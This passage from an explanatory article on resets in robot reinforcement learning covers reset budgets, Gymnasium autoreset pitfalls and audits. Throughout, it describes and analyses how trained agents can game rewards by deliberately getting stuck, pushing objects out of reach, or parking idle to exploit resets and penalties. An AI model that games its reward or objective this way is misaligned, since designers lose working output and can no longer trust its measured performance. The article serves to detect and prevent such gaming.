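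Newer work has not removed the need for outside help. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large pre-trained models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Both models reached a 65% success rate with a reset before every task, but only 0% and 2% with a reset after every 32 tasks. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks, which a robot can do alone, raised the second model's rate by about 10 percentage points. Training that model to put objects back as an extra task brought no further improvement, since that task was as hard to learn as the original one.

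A learned reset also cannot undo a physically irreversible failure. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, trained a simulated arm to reposition objects on a table without resets. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent failure, the probability of avoiding one for 50,000 steps is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

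Other systems use a more capable program to handle resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the scene through a series of tool calls after each success or failure. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the practice loop. These approaches may reduce human work, but a robot can still benefit from failing if another program repairs the damage without any penalty to the robot.

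### Does cleaning up remove the incentive to fail?

A delivery robot has no incentive to get stuck if the learner that got it stuck must also free it and drive it home. That learner loses 1 point for getting stuck, spends time working the robot loose, and still loses 4 points on the drive home.

Training separate forward and reset policies can leave a loophole if each policy is penalized only for its own steps. Suppose the forward policy loses 0.1 points for each step it drives, but the reset policy's steps do not affect the forward policy's return. If the forward policy heads for a dangerous corner after each delivery, an early abort hands control to the reset policy, which drives the robot home. The forward policy saves 4 points by relying on the reset policy, instead of the staff, to get the robot home.

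The reset policy may have a similar incentive. It earns reward when the robot reaches the depot, so if the learning algorithm counts the state after a hard reset, the policy can earn that reward by getting the robot stuck so that staff carry it there. To prevent both problems, the designer can penalize the forward policy for each reset and give the reset policy no credit for a position that staff put the robot in.

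These are predictions from the inequality for deliberate failure. Eysenbach and colleagues recorded where early aborts happened in their small grid, and most were beside a trap next to the starting square. Aborting there earned the agent no reward, so the pattern suggests clumsy exploration. A better test would use a task in which the return journey substantially reduces the forward policy's reward, and check whether aborts cluster at the start of that journey.

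### Limited reset budgets

Designers can also limit the number of resets. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that can ask for help as one of its actions. Each request uses part of a fixed budget, the agent can observe how much remains, and training ends when the budget runs out.

A budget limits exploitation but may not stop it. If the delivery robot makes 50 trips a day and staff will carry it 10 times, it can save 30 points by getting stuck after 10 deliveries. It has a reason to conserve its carries only if it may need them later, or if running out ends its chance to earn more. A strict budget can also leave a robot stranded after a genuine accident.

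Moving the robot only after repeated failures has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot loses 1 point each time it gets stuck, and staff free it on the spot the first four times and carry it to the depot on the fifth. A robot that hasn't been stuck yet should drive, because it would lose 5 points by getting stuck five times and only 4 by driving. After two accidents, it can get carried by deliberately getting stuck three more times, which loses 3 points instead of 4. The designer could prevent this by resetting the count after each delivery, although two accidents on the same trip would still make getting stuck the better choice.

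Reset budgets work best when the resets are saved for states the agent can't recover from. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect irreversible states and asks a person for help only when it enters one. Wu and colleagues used a simpler rule, resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of the robot arm's reach. This raised one model's success rate from 14% to 64%, and the rule also performed best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets.

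A fixed number of retries is a cruder limit. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) tested one on a home-built robot arm that repeatedly moved a cube into a tray and back out. They compared a rule where the arm called for help only when the cube was out of reach with one where it also called after two failures in a row. The retry limit saved no robot time, and the arm needed help about twice as often per success. Attempts to place the cube right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, close to the overall rate of 28 out of 47. Retrying was therefore usually sensible, although five short sessions are too few to be conclusive.

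### Checking the software

Some loopholes exist only in the code. Gymnasium reports termination and truncation as separate signals, but the training program still has to use them correctly. This is harder with automatic resets, which programs often use when running many copies of an environment at once, so that each copy can restart when its episode ends without waiting for the others.

An older Gymnasium documentation page, *Vector*, explains that the first observation of the new episode overwrites the last observation of the old one. The software keeps the overwritten observation in a separate information field. If a training program ignores that field, the robot's last action appears to have moved it straight to the depot.

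Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* describes three reset modes that newer versions offer. In same-step mode, the environment restarts at once and returns the new first observation. In next-step mode, it returns the true last observation and restarts on the following step. In disabled mode, the training program has to request the reset itself. The choice of mode affects both the stored observations and the values used for bootstrapping, as pseudo-rnd-thoughts points out in *The Value of Autoresetting*.

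In next-step mode, the step stored after the robot gets stuck runs from the stuck position to the depot. The program has to leave that step out of training, or the algorithm learns that being stuck leads to the depot. This error does the most harm if the program records getting stuck as a truncation.

Switching libraries can introduce this error without a warning message. Gymnasium uses next-step mode by default and cautions that some algorithms support only certain modes. The robot simulator ManiSkill hard-codes same-step mode, according to *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*.

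A simple test is to add an episode number to every observation and check that no transition used in training contains two different numbers, unless the designer wants rewards after a reset to count. The designer can also force one failure and calculate the target by hand. If getting stuck is a termination with a reward of −1, the target should be −1. If the depot has a value of 50 and γ is 0.99, a faulty program that adds the depot's discounted value would produce −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5.

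Such tests take little effort and can prove that a particular error exists, but they don't help when the designer deliberately counted rewards after a reset and overlooked how much an agent could gain by restarting.

### Auditing a trained agent

An audit should begin with a log of every reset, including its cause, where it happened and what the agent was doing. For the delivery robot, the designer can compare outward and return trips, since both use the same aisles. Being carried to the depot when it gets stuck undoes the robot's progress on the way out but saves it a drive on the way back. If the robot gets stuck on 3% of outward trips and 40% of return trips, difficult aisles probably aren't the reason, although the designer should check that it drives equally well without a parcel.

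Telrandhe and Sharma's log shows why it matters to record the cause of each human intervention. Each success required 10.4 seconds of human time with the retry limit and 2.3 seconds without it. Only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds came from stops that the limit alone had caused, while 7.1 seconds went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which could happen under either rule. The arm was not learning during these sessions, so the study is a model for record-keeping but does not test for deliberate failure.

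The next step is to compare reward with the number of tasks completed, counting all the time that passes. Under the original rule, a robot that drives both ways loses 8 points per round trip, while one that gets stuck after each delivery loses 5. But the second robot's round trip takes 100 steps, 40 driving and 60 being carried back, while the first robot's takes 80. The second robot therefore makes 10 deliveries per 1,000 steps instead of 12.5. Rising reward combined with falling output is a strong sign of reward hacking. If the designer leaves out the 60 steps of the carry, the second robot appears to make 25 deliveries per 1,000 steps, twice the first robot's rate.

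The most informative step is to remove the restart's benefit, for example by leaving the robot where it got stuck, and train it again. This step also requires the most resources. The designer also needs several new runs under the original rule for comparison, because failure rates can vary widely between runs. If the robot had learned to get stuck to gain the restart, its failure rate on return trips should fall towards the 3% seen on outward trips. If the rate stays near 40%, haste or lack of skill is more likely.

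Finally, the audit should count every attempt. Some exclusions may be fair, but readers need the success rate with and without them. Telrandhe and Sharma left out two attempts shorter than two seconds because a person was still moving the cube when those attempts began. They disclosed that they had chosen this cutoff after seeing the data, and that including the two attempts would raise the success rate from 66% to 68%.

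### When one fix opens another loophole

An agent that can no longer profit from failing may stop doing anything risky. The program that paused Tetris just before losing had found a way to postpone a bad ending forever. The delivery robot could do the same by parking. Suppose that a completed delivery earns 10 points, getting stuck costs 5 and waiting costs nothing. If the robot has a probability p of getting stuck on the way, setting off is worth

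10(1 − p) − 5p

which is negative when p is above two-thirds. With a penalty of 50, parking is already the better choice when p is above one-sixth.

A penalty for each step discourages the robot from staying parked, but it again gives the robot a reason to get stuck on a long drive. With a time limit, the robot can learn to wait to be returned to the depot if the software moves it there when time runs out and the learning algorithm treats that move as an ordinary transition. Partial-episode bootstrapping prevents this by using the value of the place where the robot was waiting.

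Failure counts can make such behaviour look like an improvement. In Honda and colleagues' tests, a conventional, non-learning planner never crashed on LabTrack-Sim because it stopped in front of walls, but its average return was 7.6, compared with 139.7 for the best learned policy. The researchers attribute this to its short planning horizon, so avoidance of a penalty may not be the cause. A learned version that combined reward centering with treating crashes as final crashed in 23% of tests instead of 70%, but drove at only 0.59 metres per second where the limit was 3.

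An agent trained without resets can also reach a successful state and stay there. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to catch a ball in a cup, with no resets and no reset policy. Once the agent had caught the ball, it kept the ball in the cup and collected reward on every step, so it never learned to catch the ball from below. In Sharma and colleagues' door task, an ordinary agent averaged 0.373 points per step during training, slightly more than the 0.329 of an agent that alternated with a reset policy. When tests began with the door open, the ordinary agent never closed it, while the agent with the reset policy always did.

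Resetting only hopeless scenes carries the opposite risk. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, success was highest just after a reset, when the objects were back within easy reach. If its training counts rewards from later tasks, a robot facing an awkward arrangement could therefore gain by pushing an object off the table. Designers who use this rule should check whether objects fall more often during tasks that are already going badly. Replacing the fallen object without tidying the rest of the scene would remove much of the robot's gain from doing this.
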